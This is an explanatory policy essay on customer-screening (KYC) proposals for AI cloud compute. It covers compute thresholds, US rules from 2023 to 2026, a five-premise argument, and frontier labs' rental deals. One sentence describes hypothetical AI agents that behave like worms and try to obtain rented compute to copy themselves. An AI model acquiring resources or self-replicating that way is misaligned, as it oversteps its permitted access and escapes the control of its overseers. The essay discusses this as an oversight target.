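# Do the actors that AI compute oversight targets rent frontier-scale cloud compute?

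## What screening cloud customers is meant to catch

In AI policy, customer screening means that a company renting out AI chips checks who its customers are, who owns them, and what they want the computing power for. Banks make similar checks under the name know-your-customer, or KYC, and the proposals for AI borrow the name and much of the procedure. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed making these checks compulsory to try to stop dangerous actors from building powerful AI on rented machines. This would work only if such actors rent large amounts of computing power from companies that a government can regulate, which skeptics doubt.

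### Chips, training and rental

AI models run on specialized processors called AI chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Developers connect thousands of these chips with fast networking to form a cluster, and house clusters in data centers, which supply the power and cooling. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run a model.

A developer first trains a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Running the trained model is called inference. Each answer takes little compute, but a service with many users can use more compute in total than the training did. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it takes a small fraction of the original compute. Outsiders can fine-tune any open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters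 anyone can download.

The size of a training run is its total FLOP, one FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, estimated that a 60-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need at least 48,000 H100s, each working at 40 percent of its peak speed. The H100 was a leading AI chip of the time, made by the American company Nvidia. At $5 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost at least $350 million.

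FLOP measures how much computation a job takes, while the H100-equivalent (H100e) measures the capacity of the hardware. It expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same total peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. For example, 100,000 chips with half an H100's peak performance count as 50,000 H100e.

Building a cluster takes a great deal of money up front, so many developers rent. The compute provider keeps the chips in its own data center, and the customer reaches them over a network, loads its own software and pays by the chip-hour. US regulators call this infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Providers range from Amazon, Microsoft and Google to neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting AI chips. Someone who types questions into a chatbot is not renting compute in this sense, because they cannot decide what the chips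 do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model for the same reason.

Rental appeals to regulators because a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access at any time and already tracks each customer's chip-hours for billing. Once an exporter has shipped a chip abroad, nobody can recall it or see how it is used there.

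### What a provider would check

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed plan. Egan and Heim later based their comment to the department on this paper. The checks would begin only above a high compute threshold, which at the time covered a handful of models, so ordinary customers would not notice them. A customer approaching the threshold would have to provide its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, along with the names, birth dates and nationalities of its key staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who actually controls a company or holds at least a quarter of it, even if someone else is listed as the owner.

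The provider would compare all this with government registries, ask in broad terms what the compute was for, and then monitor the customer's usage. If a customer had said it would run a model but its usage looked like training, the provider would review the customer again. Providers would report "high-risk" customers to the government. Possible grounds include being on the Entity List (the US list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled goods), unclear sources of funds, large data flows to or from a country of concern, and orders for far more compute than the most advanced models normally need.

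Screening is much better at establishing who a customer is and how much compute they use than at verifying their stated purpose. Cloud companies promise privacy, and some sell "confidential computing," which technically prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim therefore rely on what a provider can see from outside, namely chip-hours, the type of cluster, and how the chips connect. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use such signals to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference, but they do not think a provider can currently check what data went into a model without direct access to the customer's code or data.

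### Whom the proposals name

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 do not all have the same quarry in mind.

Egan and Heim wrote a year after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese organizations could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and the paper names "adversarial militaries and non-state actors of concern" as possible beneficiaries. Egan and Heim expected screening to reveal any substantial attempts at access by entities linked to the People's Liberation Army, China's military. They did not want a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would cost American providers business and push China toward its own technology. They proposed refusing above-threshold compute only to organizations on the Entity List without a license.

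Screening also had a domestic purpose, to show the government who was training the most advanced models so that officials could deal with those companies about safety. A footnote adds a more unusual target, AI agents that behave like computer worms. Such an agent might try to obtain compute to copy itself, and a provider that accepted only genuine legal entities as customers could turn it away.

Heim and colleagues focus on large corporations. They argue that only a few organizations can afford to develop frontier AI, and that those few are the ones to regulate. In their scheme, compute providers would secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce rules by refusing service. The scheme also covers companies that use their own chips, so that a large technology company could not escape oversight by calling its usage internal. The paper mentions terrorist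 organizations and sanctioned regions only briefly, as examples of customers to whom a country may wish to forbid sales. On this account, much of the value of screening lies in checking the reports of well-known companies.

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 split these concerns between two sets of duties (Federal Register, 2023). Companies training the most capable models, and anyone acquiring a large cluster, were to report to the government themselves. The order also drew on an existing national emergency over hostile cyber activity to cover the cloud. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to report any foreign person who used their chips to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity." The duty extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services,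 and the provisional threshold was 10^26 FLOP.

The Department of Commerce's draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed in January 2024. It was based on the Biden order and a 2021 order by President Trump that was not specifically about AI. The older concern was hackers who rent ordinary American servers, use them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and move to new servers before investigators catch up. They sometimes rent through foreign resellers, who may not track who their customers are. The department added the concern that the same people might train large models to help with or automate their attacks.

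The draft's scope reflects those origins. It covers nearly every kind of rented computing, including free trials and virtual private servers. Providers would collect basic details from all prospective customers but verify the identity only of foreign ones, so an American company with American owners would not be verified. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not count as US providers. The Secretary of Commerce could take "special measures" against proven offenders, forbidding or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers from a whole country with a bad record.

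Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the target more broadly. In Reuters' *Eying China, US proposes ‘know your customer’ cloud computing requirements*, she said the United States could not have "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want" training models on the American cloud. She argued that there was little point in denying China chips if it could get around the controls by renting them. The legal text was about foreign hackers, but Raimondo, who was responsible for it, was talking mainly about China. The two groups differ in how much compute they want, whether they have their own chips, and how well they can hide, all of which matter for screening.

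Neither document led to a working system. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Commerce Department's Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary of a law firm's alert. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the draft rule as proposed but not finalized. A separate US rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

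### The argument in five premises

For screening to catch a given actor, five things have to be true.

1. The actor needs frontier-scale compute, enough to train a model comparable with the strongest of its time.
2. It rents that compute.
3. The provider is within reach, meaning that the screening government can compel it, either because it falls under that government's laws or because the government controls its supply of chips.
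4. Screening identifies the actor, through whatever shell company or middleman it uses.
5. The identification tells the government something new that it can act on.

If any one of them fails, the actor gets through, or was never going to show up. That makes the argument a chain, and probability theory has a simple rule for chains. Take some risk, say that a certain kind of actor uses a powerful model to do great harm, and imagine all the ways it could come about, each weighted by how much harm it threatens. The share of that risk which screening can catch is then at most

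P(needs) × P(rents, given needs) × P(within reach, given both) × P(identified, given all three) × P(new and usable, given all four).

The product equals the probability that all five conditions hold. Screening prevents the harm at most that often, because the harm can still happen when all five hold, for instance if an official reads the report a month too late.

An example shows how fast the ceiling comes down. Every probability in this table is invented.

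| Premise | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Needs frontier-scale compute | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Rents it | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Provider within reach | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Screening identifies the actor | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| New information the government can act on | 0.5 | 0.11 |

Each premise here has a probability of at least 0.5, yet screening could catch only about a ninth of the risk. The table also gives a rough idea of where effort would help most. Better identity checks that raised the fourth figure from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the result to 0.17. If the fifth figure were zero, because the government already knew everything it was going to learn, perfect identity checks would add nothing.

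Ignoring the word "given" in the formula can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose half of a risk comes from actors who meet all five conditions and half from actors who meet none. Screening could then catch up to half of the risk. But estimating how common each condition is separately, then multiplying the five results of 0.5, would give about 0.03. The error arises because the conditions are correlated. For example, an actor that needs a giant cluster may be unable to hide because of that need. This is a reason to assess each kind of actor separately and to distrust any single figure for "AI risk."

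### Where the skeptics aim

Skeptics usually raise three objections, each about a different kind of actor.

They say that rival states own clusters, and that a government with its own chips and data centers doesn't need to rent from an American company, least of all for a military project. This contradicts the second premise. It also bears on the third, since a state short of chips can rent from its own country's providers, which Washington cannot order to screen anyone. Heim and Egan have a partial answer. A country might send its smaller computing jobs to foreign clouds to free its domestic chips for the big training run. The rented compute would then help the dangerous project indirectly, and a check that starts at a high threshold would miss it. Heim and Egan therefore wanted the department to watch use below the threshold too.

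The second objection is that the leading AI laboratories rent on an enormous scale but are few and well known. A skeptic can accept the first four premises for them and deny the fifth, arguing that a government learns little when a cloud company reports that its largest customer is a famous AI developer. Heim and Egan anticipated a version of this objection, that providers already investigate anyone who wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. They replied that some companies do only what the letter of the law demands, and that a common scheme would give the government consistent reports. That is a fair reply about providers, but it leaves open how much of the reports' content would be new to officials. By Heim and Egan's own count, fewer than a dozen actors were training at that scale in 2023, which makes screening cheap but also less likely to reveal anything unexpected.

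Skeptics of the first premise point out that terrorists and criminals can do damage without training a frontier model. They can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on a few chips, or misuse a commercial service. Egan and Heim largely concede this. They note that specialized models that don't need massive compute had already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They leave such cases to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to include every model would send the government too many useless reports. Raimondo's reference to "non-state actors" is hard to reconcile with this concession, unless she meant a group rich enough to train its own large model.

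The fourth premise also has doubters, mostly people from industry arguing about cost and method. When the department asked for comments in 2021, some respondents predicted that identity checks would fail because malicious cyber actors are savvy enough to avoid them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, argued for programs built on good cybersecurity practice instead of customer identification. Egan and Heim expected customers to evade checks in two ways in particular, by using shell companies and by "structuring." In banking, structuring means splitting a large transaction into pieces below the reporting limit; a developer could similarly spread its work over several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim propose ownership checks and information-sharing between providers, which might need an exception from American antitrust law.

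None of these objections settles the question for every actor. The objection about terrorists could be entirely right and still not apply to a Chinese company that rents ten thousand chips. Supporters of screening make the reverse error when they show that such companies rent compute and then list preventing bioterrorism among the benefits.

### Catching, deterring, displacing, learning

The five-premise product is a limit on catching actors, which is only one of the things a screening scheme might do. Catching an actor here means identifying it as a customer and then stopping the dangerous project by refusing the order, cutting off the chips or bringing in the police.

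Screening deters an actor that hears about the checks and gives up. Providers never see such an actor, so deterrence adds nothing to the product even when it removes the whole danger. Commerce officials clearly had deterrence in mind. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the proposal "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice."

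Displacement looks the same to the provider, but the actor carries on by other means. It rents in a country without checks, buys chips, or settles for a smaller model. Some commenters in 2021 warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Heim and Egan had the same worry about rules that only one country adopts, and added that American providers might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape them. They also expected many customers to find it hard to switch in the short run, because of data-protection laws and the need for a nearby data center. The government still gains something if displacement delays the actor by a year and doubles its costs, but the scheme has made matters worse if the actor moves from a cloud the government can see into to one it can't.

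The mildest result is learning, where the government finds something out but stops nobody. Heim and Egan proposed that American providers report twice a year how much compute customers in each region were buying. A jump in one country could be an early sign of structuring, or of a push to free up chips at home. Heim and colleagues point out that records also help investigators find out who trained a system after it has done damage. Raimondo acknowledged that learning might be all the department had planned so far. She herself raised the question of what it would do with the information, and answered, "It depends on what we find."

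It is hard to tell these outcomes apart using only the scheme's own statistics. A year with no refused customers could mean that every dangerous actor gave up, that they all went elsewhere, or that none had been renting to begin with. A year with many refusals is no easier to interpret. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim recount that reports then rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

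## What counts as frontier-scale, and what counts as renting

People who argue about screening often mean different things by "frontier-scale compute" and by "renting" it. Under the US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Malaysia is using a "significant" amount of computing power. The same company could train a model on those chips for ten years before California's AI law applied to it. If it bought the chips and kept them in someone else's building, it might not count as a cloud customer.

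### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward the total. Both laws apply to the company that develops the model, and neither requires cloud companies to screen their customers.

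President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26 FLOP, but set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. For cloud companies' reports on foreign customers, the order covered only training on a cluster in a single data center, with fast networking and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

The AI Diffusion Rule also used the 10^26 figure. The rule was a worldwide system of chip export licenses that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the rule defined the frontier as 10^26. It puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and early 2024, at about 10^25. The threshold was meant to be about ten times higher than the level existing models had reached.

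The November 2026 rule has a different kind of threshold. It applies to data centers that provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

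A TPP threshold, like a figure in H100e, measures the size of the machine, not the compute used to train a model. A customer with 700 H100s stays under 12,000,000 TPP however long it trains, and in two years it could train a model with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer that rents 3,000 H100s for a single day is far over the limit but can perform only about 10^23 FLOP.

Machine size is much easier for a compute provider to check than training compute, because the provider can count the chips before it signs the contract. Customers use the same cluster for experiments, failed runs and inference, so the provider cannot easily tell how many FLOP went into any one model. It can still use a customer's total chip-hours to rule out a large training run. Even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 28 million H100-hours, so a customer who has used 10 million has not completed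 one unless it trained mostly in a faster, less precise format.

### From FLOP to chips, time and money

Converting a training run into chips takes only a few steps. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the usual assumption is that they average about 40 percent of peak speed:

- 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100
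- 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds = about 3.42 × 10^19 FLOP per day
- 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) = about 2.9 million chip-days

That is 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $175 million, and each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $70 million. Heim and Egan estimated $350 million in 2023, assuming the same amount of computing at twice the price. Utilization matters nearly as much as price. At 30 percent of peak speed, the same run would need 39,000 chips.

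Newer chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 13,000 B200s running for 100 days.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | B200s for 100 days | H100-hours | Cost at $2.50 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
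| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 13 | 70,000 | $175,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,300 | 7 million | $18 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 13,000 | 70 million | $175 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146,000 | 64,000 | 350 million | $880 million |

These costs cover the chips for one successful run. They leave out staff, data, and the experiments that come before it.

The bottom row roughly matches the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Larger runs have very probably followed. Epoch AI had earlier found that the compute in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace had held since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, forty times the Californian threshold. It would occupy more than a million H100s for 100 days. This extrapolation is shaky because companies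 can also improve a model by using compute outside the largest runs, and they publish little about any of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the biggest developers' compute use from power capacity and spending, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

The leading developers passed 10^26 operations some time ago, and a well-funded follower can afford a training run of that size, so 10^26 no longer marks the frontier if "frontier" means the largest current runs.

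The hardware condition in Biden's order was a peak of 10^20 operations per second. That takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or half as many in 8-bit, and the order did not specify which to use. A foreign customer who trained a 10^26-operation model on 29,000 H100s over 100 days would not have met the condition under either measure, so the cloud company would not have had to report the run, even though its size equaled the order's headline threshold.

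### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which data centers usually install them. About 330 B200s also reach it, and five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks exceed it. Epoch AI rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 times an H100, so about 330 of those would also reach the limit.

At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. A customer just under the threshold would need more than a year to pass the European line and ten and a half years to pass the Californian one. To finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, it would need nearly 39 times the permitted capacity.

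By the standards of earlier American rules, 760 chips is also a small number. The Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a law firm's summary, says these amounts "do not present significant national security risks." But Chinese companies were not eligible for that exception, which explains part of the difference.

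The amount of compute needed to build a strong model is not fixed, so the new threshold may matter for frontier training even though critics could fairly call it far too low. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Many of V3's test scores were close to those of the leading American models of the time. V3's published size and amount of training data imply that the run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. But the cluster was 2.7 times the size that the November 2026 rule allows. A customer with 750 H100s could have supplied the same number of chip-hours in about five months.

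*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, also gives a justification that does not depend on training. The bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, wants to deny computing power "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). If a model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips reach only 10 percent of their peak speed, since inference tends to use them less efficiently than training does, 760 H100s produce about 375,000 tokens per second. That is enough for someone who already has a strong open-weight model to keep several thousand AI agents writing code or searching for software flaws at once.

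The choice of threshold therefore changes which companies are covered. A check that begins at 10^26 FLOP concerns a few very rich developers. One that begins at 760 H100s also covers companies that fine-tune other people's models, run a popular chatbot, or train a model well short of the best, if they are headquartered in a country the rule targets. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. Many of the companies covered at the lower threshold do not meet the first premise, that the actor needs frontier-scale compute. Evidence that hundreds of Chinese companies rent above 12,000,000 TPP would show that the rule applies to many customers, but not that hundreds of them are trying to build frontier models.

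It is also unclear whether the bureau will count compute for each company separately or for all of them together. Its explanation refers once to providing a significant volume to "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies." Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each in one data center would exceed the limit together, but none would come near it alone. Morrison Foerster reports that capacity counts across "linked" data centers, meaning those that share workloads over a network as a unified whole. It suggests that companies submit comments on both the threshold and how compute is added up.

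### Renting, owning and what lies between

American export law long treated renting a chip differently from owning one. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. This left a gap in the chip controls, which Egan and Heim wanted screening to cover. The interim final rule closes only part of that gap.

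"Rented compute" covers several arrangements, and what the people selling it know about the user varies a great deal among them.

With on-demand rental, a customer opens an account online, enters a payment card and starts a server within minutes. The provider knows a name, a card, some network addresses and the hours used, but its employees may never have spoken to the customer, and it may not know who owns the company. A rule on compute providers would clearly apply here, and the Commerce Department wrote its 2024 draft with such accounts in mind. Yet these customers seldom approach any of the thresholds. Large clouds limit how many chips a new account can start, and a big training run needs chips that sit together on a fast network, which a customer cannot assemble from scattered servers. Resellers remain a weakness, since the cloud company may not know who their customers are.

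Large training runs usually take place on reserved clusters. The customer signs a contract for hundreds or thousands of chips over months or years, and the provider's engineers often help design the network. Before committing expensive equipment to one buyer, the provider checks that the buyer can pay, so it learns the contracting company's legal identity, its finances and often its backers. A shell company can still sign such a contract, but someone has to guarantee the payments, and the guarantor's name is a good clue to who is behind the company. The provider does not normally see what the customer is computing. Provider rules fit this arrangement best because one company operates the chips, has a direct contract with the user, and can switch the cluster off.

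In some projects the customer rents the whole data center, sometimes before it is built. One company may own the land and building, a second operate the chips and a third lend the money. Everyone involved knows who the tenant is, but they may not know who is using the chips, because the tenant may be a cloud company with customers of its own. A rule on compute providers covers the companies that rent out chips but not a landlord that supplies only the building and power. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to deal with such arrangements by covering "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which makes the location of the final user's headquarters matter as well as the tenant's.

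Ownership records alone don't reliably show who uses which chips, so Epoch AI counts use separately. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run on chips owned by cloud companies, while Google rents out or otherwise assigns much of its own stock, so its AI laboratory cannot use all of it.

Colocation is closer to owning than to renting. The customer buys its own chips and pays a data center operator for floor space, electricity, cooling and physical security. The operator knows who signed the lease and how much power the equipment draws, and its staff may have watched the servers arrive. But it has no login to the machines and no record of chip-hours, so it cannot tell whether the owner is using the chips or renting them to somebody else. The operator can cut the power, but it isn't renting out compute, so a rule written for companies that do would not cover it. Export controls are easier to apply, because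 somebody had to sell the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule also applies if the use changes after the original sale, even when the current holder had no part in that sale.

A company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary and use them remotely from its home country. If a Chinese company's Singapore branch owns a cluster, there may be no outside provider and no rental contract, because one part of the corporate group is serving another. The group knows who the user is but has no reason to report it. Customer screening doesn't apply unless the law treats internal use as a service, as Heim and colleagues proposed for large technology companies. The control again applies to the sale of the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters already needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters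 in China, wherever the subsidiary is, so the seller has to identify that parent. The bureau also expects sellers and data centers to look for indirect Chinese ownership or control, which a company can have even if its headquarters and parent are elsewhere.

Export licenses can impose screening on a chip owner that no rule for cloud providers would reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers chip sales to China, requires applicants to list remote users from specified countries and requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers. The American government would otherwise have little hold over a Chinese company renting out chips inside China. Washington would still depend on the company to screen honestly, which is hard to check from abroad.

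The most common way to use frontier AI is to pay for access to a finished model through a chatbot or a programming interface. The screening proposals don't cover this kind of access. The company running the model receives every prompt and produces every answer, so it can know far more about a user's purpose than any company that rents out chips, though it may know no more about the user's identity than an email address and a card number. If the model runs on another company's cloud, that company sees one large customer, the model's developer, and not the millions of people using the model. A screening rule for compute providers would therefore identify only the developer.

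The difference between using a model and renting a machine is less clear in business contracts. Some developers sell a fixed amount of capacity that runs their model for one customer only, and some will fine-tune a model on data that the customer uploads. In both cases the customer uses a lot of compute without controlling a chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the bureau's traditional view that letting foreigners use software hosted on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Lawyers now have to work out whether such a contract, if large, gives a Chinese company "indirect access" to computing power or only the use of a program.

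## Leading AI laboratories: large renters whose identity is no secret

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. So at least some developers rent frontier-scale compute from providers within reach of the US government. It is much less obvious what the government would gain by making those providers check the identities of these two companies.

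### Who rents and who owns

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table comes from the accompanying *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026).

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Who owned most of the chips |
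|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

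By these medians, the two renters account for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100e, a little under half. The other three rent relatively little. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s at Oracle in 2024 and may have kept renting them. Meta signed several large cloud contracts in late 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the rented part of Meta's laboratory compute is about 90,000 H100e, with a one-in-four chance that none of it was running by December.

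The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI divides that capacity among the generations of Nvidia chips sold in those years, accounts for each server's power draw, and estimates 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the market price of a chip-hour gives a similar figure, 1.64 million, which makes the first estimate more credible.

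Anthropic had published no such figure. The starting point of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them, since many are Amazon's own Trainium chips. One check on the total is an Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, which held about 470,000 H100e.

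It is hard to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's computing capacity goes to their AI labs. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69 percent was running. Its finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud division, but that half serves both outside customers such as Anthropic and businesses that pay to use Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 46 percent of the running capacity, with a range from about a third to two thirds. It calls its equivalent guess for Meta "vibe-sy." The intervals in the table come from drawing each uncertain input at random many times and discarding the lowest and highest 5 percent of results, so they are only as reliable as the input ranges that Epoch AI's researchers chose.

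Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five developers' combined share of use at "probably" under half. The medians in the table come to 38 percent of the world's working chips if a new chip takes three months to install, and about half if it takes six.

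A government could therefore reach most of the world's rented compute by regulating a handful of American companies, with two small qualifications. Meta is one of the five big owners but had no cloud business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again, so the neocloud's formal customer is Microsoft, whoever is using the machines.

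### Deals that blur the line

Amazon and Google were already renting chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with their own, and in 2026 SpaceX began doing the same. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had used for its own models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, attributes the decision to delays and mismatched chips that SpaceX ran into when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of its larger successor, Colossus 2. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), by October the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, running into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, agreed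 to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month.

A customer-screening law would require SpaceX, as a compute provider, to check Anthropic and Google but not its own laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that this laboratory still had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents available in mid-2026, nearly twice what it had used at the end of 2025.

Anthropic is moving away from the ordinary cloud. Its stock market prospectus describes a program called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic also has about $161 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters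 story published by KSL.

Anthropic will still be a tenant in the data centers that headlines call "its own." Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Screening rules fit this kind of tenancy badly. One company may lease Anthropic the chips, another may run the building, and Anthropic may control the machines itself. The arrangement would then resemble colocation, and perhaps nobody would be renting out compute in the sense a cloud rule would use.

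Anthropic's stated reason for the program is commercial. It wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute while competing with it. But as the program grows, the cloud companies would see a smaller part of what Anthropic does, just as they would if it were avoiding the rules. That will take a while, because an amended version of the prospectus commits Anthropic to pay the three clouds at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

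### What a name would tell the government

Egan and Heim's plan would require Google to ask Anthropic for its certificate of incorporation and registered address. A skeptic can easily argue that accurate answers would be of no use to anyone, because Anthropic's identity and large compute purchases are already public. Anthropic (2026) announced on its website that it had signed for "multiple gigawatts" of Google's chips. Its prospectus names its main suppliers and the sums involved. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) maps the company's compute commitments and forecasts the resulting carbon emissions.

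Ownership checks add little. Egan and Heim wanted the names of people who own at least 25 percent of a customer, but publicly traded American companies already have to disclose holders of more than 5 percent. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would probably not have required cloud providers to verify either company's identity, because it applied that requirement only to foreign customers.

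OpenAI and Anthropic satisfy the first four of the five premises about as fully as any customer could. The fifth is close to zero for an identity check, so the product of all five is also close to zero.

Laws that bind developers directly strengthen the objection. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or it becomes clear that the model will. The company must also test the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request, including a record of the computing resources used in training.

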